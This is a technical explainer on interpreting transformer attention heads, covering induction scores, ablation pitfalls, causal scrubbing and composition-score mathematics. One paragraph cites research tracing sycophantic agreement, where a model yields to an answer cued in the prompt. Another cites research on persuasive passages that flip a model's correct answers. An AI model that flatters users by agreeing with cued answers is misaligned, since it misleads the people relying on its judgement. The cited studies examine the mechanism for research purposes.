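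Their selection of heads is also a problem. They took the top 2% of heads in each layer, which is less than one head, so they rounded up to one. In the smallest model trained on natural text, only three of the 12 heads selected this way had a positive score. If they ablated the same 12, most of the heads they removed were not induction heads.

### How general damage looks like a specific role

Ablating a single head can also overstate its importance. Fedorchenko and Alumäe found pairs of heads in the same layer that write nearly opposite vectors, so most of their output cancels. If one head adds 5 and the other subtracts 4, the pair contributes 1. Removing the first head leaves −4, a change of 5, but removing both leaves 0, a change of 1. In the Llama system, blocking one head of such a pair raised the word error rate from about 3.5% to between 45% and 56%, while blocking both raised it only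 to between 3.8% and 7.2%. Blocking that one head had the largest effect of any single head, but most of the added errors came from its partner's output, which was no longer cancelled.

Measures of induction are especially sensitive to general damage, because a model that can no longer predict anything can't copy either. Wang removed two directions from the residual stream of several models at every layer. In Pythia-6.9B this destroyed 89.5% of the induction gain, while removing two random directions destroyed 0.2%. But it also raised the loss on ordinary text by 8.6 nats. Uniform guessing among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8, so the model can have kept little of its ability to predict text. In GPT-2 small, the same removal destroyed 92.3% of the gain and raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.6 nats, which is more selective but still severe. In Pythia-6.9B, the directions could as accurately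 be called critical to prediction in general as critical to induction, which is how Wang describes them.

Even a selective ablation effect doesn't show what a head does. Removing the previous-token heads of Pythia 1B eliminates the few correct continuations of repeated patterns that the model otherwise produces. But *Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports nearly the same result for a non-overlapping set of heads selected for induction.

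## Different mechanisms behind the same induction score

Ablation can show that a model depends on a head, but not how the head finds its target. Researchers often fill that gap with an inference from the prefix-matching score:

1. A head scores highly on repeated random tokens.
2. A head in the induction circuit, fed by a previous-token head, would score highly on them.
3. Therefore the head is part of such a circuit.

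An induction score doesn't prove that a particular mechanism produced it, because researchers have found several other mechanisms that produce the same score.

### Two definitions under one name

*Some common confusion about induction heads* traces the mistake to Anthropic's two definitions of an induction head. The mechanistic definition specifies both a behaviour and the path through the weights that produces it, while the behavioural one, from Olsson and colleagues, specifies only what a head does on repeated random tokens. A head that meets the mechanistic definition also meets the behavioural one, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

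Introductions to the subject often switch between two meanings of "induction head". They describe induction heads as a two-head circuit and then report that induction heads may account for most in-context learning. The first statement is about tiny models whose weights researchers have traced, and the second is about heads in large models that researchers have identified only by their scores.

In defence of the score, the post's author suspects that Olsson and colleagues chose a continuous measure over a yes-or-no one because they meant it as a signal for finding heads worth studying. This is a good defence of the measure, but not of papers that label heads by their score and investigate no further. Fittschen and colleagues label heads that score above 0.3, but they also removed the previous-token heads and built the circuit by hand, so they have separate evidence for the mechanism.

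The score can also help rule out an explanation. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) describes "opinion heads" in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which respond to a cue that names an answer. To check whether these are just induction heads that repeat the answer, the paper scored all 1,024 heads for prefix matching and copying, and counted a head as an induction head if it was in the top 5% on both. Seven heads qualified, and none of the ten strongest opinion heads was among them. But two or three heads would qualify by chance if the two scores were unrelated, so the cut-off doesn't isolate a very distinct group. The check also covers only literal induction, so it could miss a head that matches on meaning.

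### Several ways to reach the same token

In the original circuit, an earlier head changes the keys that the induction head reads. It can change the query instead, and *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* sets out the two versions side by side. In the text "A B C A", they work like this:

| Step | K-composition | Q-composition |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier head | At position 2, attends to position 1 and writes "A came before" | At position 4, attends to the earlier A and writes "position 1" |
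| Later head's query | "A" | "position 2", one place further on |
| Matching key | "A came before", at position 2 | "position 2", at position 2 |
| Outcome | Attends to B | Attends to B |

Both circuits can get a perfect induction score, but they depend on different heads. Removing the previous-token heads would break the first circuit, and removing the duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token, would break the second. The paper examines Q-composition because it resembles an influential model of human memory, in which a word brings back the context where a person learned it, and that context cues the next word.

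Olsson and colleagues reported evidence of the second mechanism in GPT-2 and called it "pointer arithmetic". It requires position information in the residual stream, which GPT-2 has because it adds a position embedding to each token's embedding. The models that Olsson and colleagues trained don't do this, so those models couldn't use the mechanism. A circuit found in one family of models may therefore differ from the circuit in another, even when their induction scores are identical.

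Heads can also differ in how much text they match. A standard induction head needs only the current token to match. A long-prefix head attends to C after A B C … A B, but not after B alone. The usual test barely separates the two because it repeats a whole block of tokens. With a block of 50 tokens, only the first of the 49 scored positions has a one-token match. At the other 48, at least two tokens match, so a head that requires a two-token match could still score 0.98.

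GPT-2 small contains such a head. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) compared its heads 5.1 and 5.5. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a layer's output as a sum of a few directions, called features, many of which a person can interpret. The features that 5.1 contributed to most were active when at least two tokens matched. The researchers then tested both heads on random tokens with matches of different lengths. When one token matched, head 5.5 scored about 0.7 and head 5.1 scored below 0.3, but 5.1 rose above 0.7 with longer matches.

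They found the same difference in real text. They took passages with long matches and replaced the second-to-last matching token with a random one, so that only the last token still matched. Head 5.1's average attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. Yet *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* found that 5.1 had the highest matching score in the model on the standard test, even though it is a poor example of the rule that defines induction heads.

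A milder ambiguity is which layers the circuit occupies. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, trained attention-only transformers with three layers and one head per layer on a simple induction task. The previous-token head and the induction head can occupy layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. The algorithm is the same in each case, but when the induction head is in layer 3, its score doesn't show whether it reads from the head in layer 1 or layer 2.

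The starting weights decide which circuit wins, but not only by strengthening the winner's own connection. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 tended to win when the connection between those layers started out strong. But the circuit in layers 1 and 3 benefited from a strong connection between layers 1 and 2, which it doesn't use, and the circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need strong connections both between its own layers and between layers 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues suggest that the two circuits that start in layer 1 can share its previous-token head, while the circuit in layers 2 and 3 competes with both for the same layers. A strong connection between layers 2 and 3 may therefore hold back the circuit in layers 1 and 3 and leave room for the one in layers 1 and 2.

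### How much the two-head circuit explains

Even if a head belongs to the two-head circuit, the circuit may not explain all of the head's behaviour. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used causal scrubbing to measure how much it explains. A hypothesis about a circuit implies that some information doesn't matter to the circuit. Causal scrubbing replaces that information with values from another, randomly chosen text. If the hypothesis is right, the model should predict about as well as before.

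The researchers studied a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, one previous-token head and two induction heads. They tested it on web text, at tokens after which induction tends to be useful. The intact model had a loss of 0.160. When the induction heads' outputs came from another text, the loss rose to 0.213. The difference, 0.053, is what the hypothesis has to explain:

share recovered = (0.213 − loss after scrubbing) / 0.053

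The simple account makes three claims. The induction heads build their queries from the current token's embedding, their keys from the previous-token head's output, and their values from the embedding of the token they attend to. The researchers scrubbed each part separately and then all three together, and refined the hypothesis step by step:

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
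|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-head circuit only | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also what other first-layer heads write on average | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also matches on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also treats three first-layer heads as always attending to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Also allows for exceptions in the previous-token head's attention | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

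The simple circuit recovers only about a third of the heads' effect, giving a loss of about 0.194. Each of its three claims is partly right, but the errors compound (0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 ≈ 0.36).

The first refinement adds little to the algorithm. First-layer heads often attend to the current token, which changes its representation in a predictable way, and the induction heads have learned to use the changed version. The fourth row of the table is a similar correction. Some first-layer heads attend to every copy of the current token. All the copies have the same embedding, so the result is the same as attending to the current token alone, but averaging the attention over many texts hides this. Matching on three tokens, however, changes the rule itself. The last refinement accounts for the previous-token head skipping the apostrophe in "I've" and attending two places back after "a" or "an".

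Most of what the refinements recover is still a search for earlier matching text, followed by copying, so it would be wrong to call the standard account 65% false. But a hypothesis can also recover more just by being less specific. A version that left several first-layer heads unrestricted reached 91%, and one that treated everything as important would reach 100% without explaining anything. The percentages also depend on which tokens are tested, and they are lower when the test covers all tokens.

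*Some common confusion about induction heads* leaves open whether the two-head account is mostly true but missing details, or describes only a small part of what happens. Either way, if the account has to be amended this much for a two-layer model, an induction score is weak evidence for it in a model with dozens of layers. Barez and colleagues also write that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models with MLPs. The ablations in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* don't settle the question, because they don't show what the induction heads read from the previous-token heads.

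### What high-scoring heads do on ordinary text

In random tokens, exact repetition is almost the only pattern a head can use, while ordinary text contains many other kinds of match. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes a tool for browsing a language model's attention heads and applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The tool plots every head by measures such as layer and induction score, shows passages in which a head attends strongly, and breaks attention and output down into interpretable features. Its induction score is a head's average attention to B after A B … A, measured on ordinary text instead of random tokens.

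Induction heads appeared in all parts of the model. Heads in early layers mostly copied after exact matches, while those in middle layers often matched more loosely. In a poem, one head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" hadn't occurred before, so this can't be literal induction. The query contained a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key contained a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. Although the matching was loose, the head copied in the ordinary way, reading a line break and promoting another.

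The same head also performs literal induction on a repeated "I'm", which can give it a fairly high score. The score doesn't reflect the rhyme, because it counts only identical tokens. Other heads matched words across languages, antonyms, relatives such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists.

Another head in Claude 3.5 Haiku helps the model select answers to multiple-choice questions. It copies whatever it attends to, much as an induction head does, but it attends to content that the model has marked as relevant. The same pattern appeared in sentiment classification and dialogue. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this is one general behaviour, but they don't have a description precise enough to test.

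A head may also have several unrelated roles. An early head that measures the width of lines also connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words. It attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither its attention patterns nor its features had revealed. In GPT-2 small, Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten features most closely tied to each head and found only 14 of the 144 heads with a single apparent role. Their estimate that 90% of heads have several roles is rough, because the method depends on human judgement and could miss a theme that a head's features share. An induction score at best measures one role of such a head, and doesn't show how much of the head's work that role makes up.

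High-scoring heads can work differently within one circuit, such as the one GPT-2 small uses to predict who receives an object. Four of the circuit's heads, 5.5, 6.9, 9.6 and 9.9, are in the model's top 10% for both prefix matching and copying. Given "When John and Mary got to the shop, John handed some milk to", heads 5.5 and 6.9 help to detect that "John" is repeated, and the later heads 9.6 and 9.9 copy "Mary". The copying score measures a head's direct effect on the logits, but 5.5 and 6.9 affect the answer indirectly, by steering other heads' attention.

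Kissane and colleagues also examined what the layers containing heads 5.5 and 6.9 pass on. At the second "John", important features indicated whether the name had come before or after "and". To test this, they replaced the two layers' attention outputs at that position with outputs from a different prompt. When the new prompt had other names and extra filler text but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and", 93% of the correct name's advantage remained, relative to removing the outputs altogether. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", 43% remained. Plain induction would supply part of this signal, since the token after the first "John" is "and". But here the model uses the signal to determine which name to avoid, not to predict that "and" comes next.

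Heads also differ in how they attend to a phrase that has occurred several times. The usual test with two copies can't show this, because each token in the second copy has only one earlier occurrence. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) repeated a phrase from *Richard III* seven times and looked at induction heads in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Head 1 attended mostly to the latest repetition, head 6 attended mostly to the first, and head 4 spread its attention over all of them. Head 7 was similar to head 4 but also attended to neighbouring tokens.

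When Saanum and Schulz scrambled the words of the third repetition, heads 4 and 7 nearly stopped attending to it. In another test, they mixed three scrambled versions of the phrase, each appearing three times. Head 7 at first attended to all versions equally, and later mainly to earlier copies of the current one. Saanum and Schulz suggest that the heads may use an adaptive learning mechanism, perhaps one based on prediction errors. But matching on longer prefixes might be enough to explain the results. Scrambling changes the tokens before each word, so a head like 5.1 in GPT-2 small would also prefer the version in which the preceding words match. The attention patterns alone don't show which explanation is right.

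### Kinds of induction that the score misses

Some heads copy whole words rather than single tokens. Feucht and colleagues call them concept induction heads and find them with a causal test. Suppose the tokenizer splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". The first half of a prompt contains random tokens followed by "waxwing", and the second half repeats the random tokens and "w". In a second prompt, the researchers replace the first half with other tokens, so there is nothing to copy. They take a head's output just before the repeated "w" in the first prompt and insert it at the same position in the second. The concept copying score is the resulting increase in the probability of "ax", which is two tokens ahead of that position. A head that copies one token at a time would carry "w" there, so a head that makes "ax" more likely has probably carried the whole word.

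A head could also do this by carrying any two tokens in a row. Feucht and colleagues tested this with random tokens in place of words, and the largest effects were at most a third as large as with words. They also used the same causal method to score heads for copying single random tokens. The two scores were not correlated, and few heads ranked near the top on both. Concept heads tend to attend to the end of the next word ("wing") rather than to its first token, so the prefix-matching score measures their attention at the wrong token. The division isn't absolute, since head 11.2 in Llama-2-7b ranks third for copying single tokens but also attends to the ends of words.

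Ablation supports the distinction between concept heads and token heads. In Llama-2-7b, replacing concept heads' outputs with their averages made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but not at literal copying. Doing the same to token heads destroyed its ability to copy nonsense, though it could still copy English words. With 32 token heads ablated, it paraphrased sentences that it would otherwise have repeated exactly. Llama-3-8b, ablated the same way, rewrote a Python loop as shorter, equivalent code. The results for token heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

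Concept heads seem to carry information that is independent of language. Feucht and colleagues recorded the outputs of 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7b was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, then inserted them into the model's run on a prompt that asked for a different word in Chinese. The model then tended to give the Chinese word for "child".

Other heads continue an abstract pattern instead of copying words. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B two examples of a rule and an incomplete third, such as "cat dog cat, pen cup pen, sun map". The model completed 95% of such problems correctly. Literal induction can't complete this example, because "map" hasn't occurred before. The researchers propose three stages. Early heads label each token by its role in the pattern, A or B.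 Symbolic induction heads then predict the next role, and later heads look up the token with that role in the current example.

To find the symbolic induction heads, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts with the same tokens but different rules, and moved one head's output from one prompt to the other. If the head carries the predicted role, the model's answer should switch. Across all heads, the size of this effect correlated at only 0.13 with the prefix-matching score. They conclude that no head is both a symbolic and a standard induction head. This is a little too strong, because a few heads could do both even when the overall correlation is low. The effect's correlation with function vector scores, which measure how far a head carries a representation of the task, was 0.82. This may help explain why Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot learning in large models depends more on function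 vector heads than on heads with high induction scores. Some function vector heads may also perform induction, but over roles instead of tokens.

Some heads depend on distant text in ways that nobody has yet described. In a comment under *Some common confusion about induction heads*, its author reports an experiment on GPT-2 small that replaced the distant context with random text in the input to one head at a time. This raised the loss considerably for some heads with low induction scores. The author didn't know whether these heads perform some form of induction on natural text or do something else.

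The standard score doesn't apply to masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks using text on both sides, because the current token is hidden. *Induction in Both Directions* instead uses "induction score" to mean the gain in the correct token's log-probability when the surrounding passage also appears elsewhere in the text. Two-layer models gained 4.13 nats when the other copy came earlier and 4.07 when it came later, so a test that used only earlier copies would miss the second gain.

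These models use text on both sides of the blank, so their circuit isn't simply a stronger version of the usual one. When they could see nearby text only to the left of the blank, they gained 2.23 nats, compared with 3.46 for matching models that write from left to right. With nearby text visible on both sides, they gained 4.39. One set of heads passes on the token to the left of the blank, another passes on the token to its right, and later heads use both to find the matching passage. In the paper's test with two conflicting passages, one matching only on the left and the other only on the right, the models gave the two answers nearly equal probability. Removing the main previous-token head shifted the prediction towards the answer that matched on the right, and removing the main next-token head shifted it towards the answer that matched on the left.

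## The composition score: how strongly two heads are connected by their weights

The composition score measures how much the directions an earlier head writes to in the residual stream overlap with the directions a later head reads from. It is computed from the weights alone, without any input text. It can help find which earlier head, if any, supplies the information that a later head matches on, which an induction score doesn't show.

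### Norms, singular values and three formulas

The Frobenius norm of a matrix A, written ‖A‖ here, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It measures the overall size of a matrix, much as length does for a vector.

Singular values break that size down by direction. Every matrix maps certain perpendicular input directions to perpendicular output directions, stretching each by a factor called a singular value. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared singular values, so a matrix with singular values 3 and 1 has a norm of √10, or about 3.16, and its first direction accounts for 9/10 of the squared norm. The QK or OV matrix of a head with 64-entry queries, keys and values has at most 64 nonzero singular values.

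Elhage and colleagues define one score for each kind of composition. With head 1 in an earlier layer than head 2, the scores are:

- K-composition: ‖W_QK(2) W_OV(1)‖ / (‖W_QK(2)‖ ‖W_OV(1)‖)
- Q-composition: ‖W_QK(2)ᵀ W_OV(1)‖ / (‖W_QK(2)‖ ‖W_OV(1)‖)
- V-composition: ‖W_OV(2) W_OV(1)‖ / (‖W_OV(2)‖ ‖W_OV(1)‖)

The transpose in the second formula comes from the attention logit, x(i)ᵀ W_QK x(j). The key side, x(j), is to the right of W_QK, so an earlier head that writes to it gives the product W_QK W_OV, as in the first formula. An earlier head that writes to the query side, x(i), gives W_OVᵀ W_QK. The second formula uses the transpose of this product, W_QKᵀ W_OV, which has the same norm.

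The mistake is easy to make because matrix layouts differ between papers and code libraries. Wang compares each QK and OV matrix with the version TransformerLens computes, so an accidental transpose shows up as soon as the model loads.

The attention logit also has a term in which the earlier head contributes to both the query and the key. Elhage and colleagues don't define a score for it. Wang shows that a score defined in the same way could never exceed the pair's K-composition or Q-composition score, so the term is absent if either kind of composition is absent. Across the 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head in GPT-2 small, this score was at most 0.35 times the smaller of the other two scores.

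### The squared score as a weighted average

Write R for the later head's matrix (W_QK, its transpose or W_OV) and W for the earlier head's OV matrix. R has input directions v₁, v₂ and so on, output directions u₁, u₂ and so on, and singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on. W has output directions a₁, a₂ and so on, input directions b₁, b₂ and so on, and singular values s₁, s₂ and so on. All the directions have length 1. Each matrix is then a sum over its directions:

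R = Σ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ and W = Σ sₗ aₗ bₗᵀ

Multiplying the two sums gives

RW = Σ σₖ sₗ (vₖ · aₗ) uₖ bₗᵀ

where the sum covers every combination of k and l. The dot product vₖ · aₗ is the cosine of the angle θₖₗ between a direction the later head reads and a direction the earlier head writes. Since the u's are perpendicular to one another and so are the b's, the squared norm of RW is the sum of the squared coefficients, σₖ² sₗ² cos² θₖₗ. The last step is to divide by ‖R‖² and ‖W‖². If pₖ is the share of σₖ² in the sum of R's squared singular values, and qₗ is the same share for W, then

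score² = Σ pₖ qₗ cos² θₖₗ

The p's and the q's each add up to 1, so the squared score is a weighted average of squared cosines and lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 only if everything the earlier head writes is perpendicular to everything the later head reads, and 1 only if each matrix has a single direction and those two directions coincide.

Suppose R has singular values 3 and 1, so its shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and W has singular values 2 and 1, so its shares are 0.8 and 0.2. In the table, any two directions that don't coincide are perpendicular:

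| Directions that coincide | Squared score | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The two strongest | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.85 |
| The two weakest | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Strongest with strongest, weakest with weakest | 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Each one's strongest with the other's weakest | 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26 | 0.51 |

In the first two rows, the heads share exactly one direction, but the scores differ by a factor of six. Once the strongest directions match, matching the weakest too raises the score only from 0.85 to 0.86.

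Yamagiwa and colleagues consider this weighting a defect because a few dominant directions can determine the score and hide how much the heads' subspaces overlap overall. They propose the projection kernel, which weights all directions equally. Wang defends the weighting. A key direction that no query matches has a singular value near zero in W_QK and can't affect the attention logits, however well the earlier head writes to it. Using W_K alone as the later head's matrix would count that direction in full.

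The defence holds for the later head's weights, but singular values measure only how strongly a head transmits a signal, not how large the incoming signal is. A direction with a small singular value can still matter if the earlier head receives a large input along it, and a direction with a large singular value may carry no signal.

### The chance level

In a residual stream with d entries, the squared cosines between a random direction and d perpendicular axes add up to 1. No axis is special, so each squared cosine is 1/d on average. If the earlier head's output directions were random, every term in the weighted average would therefore have the same expected value, and the expected squared score would be exactly 1/d whatever the singular values are.

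For GPT-2 small, with d = 768, the corresponding score is √(1/768), or about 0.036. For Pythia-6.9B, whose residual stream has 4,096 entries, it is 0.016. A score of 0.03 is therefore below chance in the first model and almost twice the chance level in the second. (Strictly, 0.036 is the root of the average squared score, and the average score is slightly lower. With a single direction on each side, it would be 0.029.)

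The spread of random pairs around this value does depend on the singular values. If each head had 64 equal singular values, Wang's formula for the variance implies that nearly all random pairs would score between 0.035 and 0.037. Even a small difference in score can therefore be much larger than chance would produce. For heads 4.7 and 8.10 in GPT-2 small, Wang reports a squared score 15.7 standard deviations above its expected value, which works out to a score of only about 0.043.

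In a randomly initialised model of the same shape, about 2% of head pairs score more than two standard deviations above chance and about 2% score more than two below, as the theory predicts. After training, most pairs fall outside that range, according to Wang's map of all the connections in the model. A score well above chance therefore shows that training has oriented two heads relative to each other, but such scores are far too common to identify a circuit.

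Elhage and colleagues instead generated random matrices of the same shapes and subtracted their average score, so zero on their diagram means chance rather than no overlap. This corrects for the model's width, but it doesn't show whether a difference of 0.01 is large or small for a particular pair of heads.

### Why two identity matrices score at chance

The composition score can be at chance level even when the later head reads everything the earlier head writes. Suppose R and W are both identity matrices with 768 rows and columns, which leave every vector unchanged. The earlier head then writes equally in every direction, the later head reads equally from every direction, and nothing gets lost between them. Each matrix has a norm of √768, and so does their product, so the score is √768/768, or about 0.036, which is exactly the chance level.

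This follows from the weighted average, in which each of the 768 directions has a share of 1/768 for both heads. Each direction the later head reads coincides with one that the earlier head writes and is perpendicular to the other 767, so the squared score is 768 × (1/768)², or 1/768. Rotating either matrix's directions at random would not change the score, because the later head reads all directions equally.

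Wang considers this the right result. The score is meant to find selective connections, and a pair that communicates equally over every direction isn't selective. A different denominator would give the identity matrices, and every other perfectly matched pair, the maximum score, but the chance level would then vary from pair to pair. On the squared scale, it would be 1/768 for two heads with one direction each and 64/768 for two heads with 64 equally strong directions.

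This denominator therefore makes sense for finding unusual connections. It is misleading for measuring how much of one head's output another head can read, since with two identity matrices the second head can read all of it.

Real heads have too low a rank to be identity matrices, but a milder version of the problem affects them. Two heads with 64 equally strong directions each would score √(1/64), or 0.125, if all 64 coincided. Two heads with one direction each would score 1 for an equally exact match. A score of 0.1 can therefore come from a nearly complete overlap spread over many directions or from a slight overlap between a few strong ones.

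### The bug in the 2021 diagram

Elhage and colleagues published the first diagram of composition scores, covering every pair of heads in a two-layer attention-only model. They found significant K-composition between one first-layer head, the previous-token head, and some of the second-layer heads, which turned out to be induction heads, but no significant Q- or V-composition. They concluded that most heads took no part in composition, and speculated that induction was the only kind of composition useful enough to displace heads that work alone.

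After publication they discovered a bug in their library for multiplying large low-rank matrices. The library reordered products because this can greatly reduce the computation needed. Reordering doesn't change some quantities: AB and BA have the same trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) and the same nonzero eigenvalues. But the library also reordered products when computing the Frobenius norm, which can change with the order. For example, if A is a 2-by-2 matrix with a 1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere, and B has its only 1 in the top left, then AB is all zeros but BA equals A, so their norms are 0 and 1.

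For K-composition, with W_Q and W_K from the later head and W_O and W_V from the earlier one, the intended numerator was

‖W_Qᵀ W_K W_O W_V‖

What the library computed was either ‖W_K W_O W_V W_Qᵀ‖ or ‖W_V W_Qᵀ W_K W_O‖.

A valid shortcut uses the fact that the squared norm of a matrix is the trace of its transpose times itself, and that reordering the factors cyclically doesn't change the trace. Wang uses this to reduce the largest multiplication for each pair of heads in GPT-2 small by a factor of 144, with no approximation.

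The wrong quantity contains two comparisons, one between what the earlier head writes and what the later head's key reads (W_K W_O), and one between what the earlier head reads and what the later head's *query* reads (W_V W_Qᵀ). The intended score contains only the first comparison, and its weighted average involves the directions the earlier head writes but not the ones it reads.

An idealised induction head shows the difference. Its query reads the current token's identity from direction t, and its key reads the preceding token's identity from direction p, perpendicular to t. Two earlier heads both write to p. One is a previous-token head, which reads t. The other reads unrelated information from a third perpendicular direction, z:

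| Earlier head | Reads | Writes | K-composition score | Quantity computed in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | t | p | 1 | 1 |
| Unrelated head | z | p | 1 | 0 |

Induction requires the query and the earlier head to read the same kind of information, because the head has to match the current token with an earlier one. The faulty calculation tested for this by accident. It responded strongly to induction and filtered out other composition. (Elhage and colleagues describe it as comparing the query with the subspace *into* which the previous-token head moves data, but by their formula it is the subspace *from* which that head reads.)

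The bug affected only this diagram. The corrected version shows more composition than the original, but K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before. The main addition is that two of the induction heads also use the output of a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. This fits Redwood Research's causal scrubbing results for another two-layer model, in which matches on three tokens also mattered.

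A separate experiment supported the claim about V-composition. Elhage and colleagues ran the model repeatedly with its attention patterns frozen, feeding in head outputs saved from earlier runs, to remove the contribution of one head's values passing through another. Removing it made little difference to the loss. Because the attention patterns were frozen, the test couldn't detect Q- or K-composition, some of which was missing from the diagram.

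The faulty diagram was convincing because it picked out the heads that induction requires in theory. But the correct formula also picks them out, though less cleanly, so finding them couldn't show which formula the library had used. It also couldn't reveal connections that the diagram had left out. A better check is to run the code on small matrices whose scores can be worked out by hand, including some that should score zero, or to compare the fast calculation with a slow one for a few pairs of heads.

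The same caution applies to later tests of the score. Yamagiwa and colleagues computed K-composition scores for a two-layer attention-only model from TransformerLens. They expected high scores between each of the top two previous-token heads and the strongest induction head, but only one of these pairs scored high, and many other pairs also scored relatively high. Their projection kernel was large for both expected pairs and small for the rest, which they take as evidence in its favour. It may be, but the argument again assumes that their expectation was right. The induction head might make little use of the second previous-token head, in which case the low score would be correct. Removing that head's output from the induction head's keys would help test this.

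### What the formula leaves out

The raw weights don't show how layer normalisation changes what a head reads. Part of the change is fixed, since the model always subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. Researchers can fold both operations into the later head's matrices before computing the score. Otherwise, the score would count an entry with a gain of zero, even though the later head never receives it.

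Folding can change the score a lot, because the score depends on how a given connection is divided between the two matrices. In the earlier example, both pairs of directions coincide and the score is 0.86. If the earlier head wrote ten times as strongly along the weaker direction and the later head read it a tenth as strongly, the product of the matrices would be the same, but the score would fall to 0.20. Yamagiwa and colleagues raise this as a general objection to the formula, and found that composition scores in GPT-2 small changed substantially when they applied TransformerLens's standard simplification of the weights. Scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if the weights were prepared in the same way.

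Wang points out that the input-dependent scale factor that remains after folding is the same for everything a head reads at a position. It therefore doesn't affect which earlier head connects most strongly to a given later head. But each layer applies its own factor, so the strength of a path through several layers does depend on these factors. Elhage and colleagues also warn that paths through different sets of layers are hard to compare.

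For Q- and K-composition, the formula also uses a single QK matrix for all distances, which is inaccurate for models with rotary embeddings.

The composition score doesn't account for the layers between two heads. Its formula is the same whether the heads are in adjacent layers or ten layers apart, although the layers between them can change what the earlier head wrote to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons delete information by reading a direction and writing its negative. If so, a pair can score high even though little of the earlier head's signal reaches the later one. A pair may also score at chance despite a strong indirect connection, if an MLP converts the earlier head's output into a form that the later head reads.

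*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong et al., 2026) adapts the score to deal with this. It studies multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly until a persuasive passage argues for a wrong option. A few heads in the middle layers copy whichever option they attend to, and the passage changes the answer largely by redirecting their attention. In Llama-3, restoring only the attention pattern of head 17.24 to what it was without the passage raised the probability of the correct option by 42 percentage points, compared with 47 for restoring the head's whole output.

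To find out which earlier heads do the redirecting, Sun and colleagues placed an average Jacobian matrix between the two heads' weights. It estimates how a small change in the earlier head's output changes the later head's input, after all the layers and normalisation in between. The heads that aligned best were in the layers where replacing attention outputs had the largest effect on the answer, generally several layers before the copying heads. Replacing attention outputs in the layers immediately before the copying heads had much less effect.

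The scores' agreement with an intervention is encouraging, although it holds only at the level of layers. The adapted score also lacks one of the original's main attractions, which is that it doesn't depend on a choice of texts. The Jacobian is averaged over a collection of texts that the researchers chose, and a different collection could change the result.

The composition score doesn't measure whether any input uses the connection. In Wang's words, weights show "potential connectivity, not traffic". The formula doesn't include either head's attention pattern. An earlier head that nearly always attends to the first token may write almost the same small vector at every position. Its output then gives a later head no information about the text, even if its output directions match that head's keys well.

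Two heads can also be connected before the model uses the connection. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland and colleagues) reports this in a two-layer model followed through training. The induction heads' composition scores with other first-layer heads fell in later stages, so the score became more selective as the circuit developed.

Scoring one pair at a time also hides interactions between several earlier heads. Reversing the sign of an OV matrix doesn't change its norm or the norm of any product that contains it. Two opposing heads like those Fedorchenko and Alumäe found could therefore have the same high score with a later head, although little of their combined output would reach that head.

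## Corrections to the composition score and tests against known circuits

Elhage and colleagues tested the composition score on a two-layer model. GPT-2 small is a harder test because it has far more pairs of heads, and researchers know from experiments how some of those heads work together. In its circuit for predicting who receives an object, inhibition heads use their values to read a signal from duplicate-token heads. The inhibition heads then change the queries of the mover heads, which makes the mover heads attend less to the repeated name and more to the recipient's name.

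A good score should therefore show strong V-composition between duplicate-token heads and inhibition heads, and strong Q-composition between inhibition heads and mover heads. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that these pairs did not reliably score higher than pairs with a random head, so they scored single directions instead of whole heads. Two later papers instead tried ignoring how strongly a head uses each direction and comparing each pair with similar pairs in the same trained model.

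### Splitting a head into single directions

An OV matrix with 64 nonzero singular values is a sum of 64 component matrices, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. Merullo and colleagues scored each component of the earlier head separately against the whole matrix of the later head.

The score of a whole head can hide a strong component because it is an average. If qₗ is component l's share of the head's squared singular values, then

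(score of the head)² = Σ qₗ × (score of component l)²

Suppose one component has a share of 1% and scores 0.3, while the other 63 score at the chance level of 0.036. The head as a whole scores only 0.047. The component's singular value doesn't affect its score, because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator.

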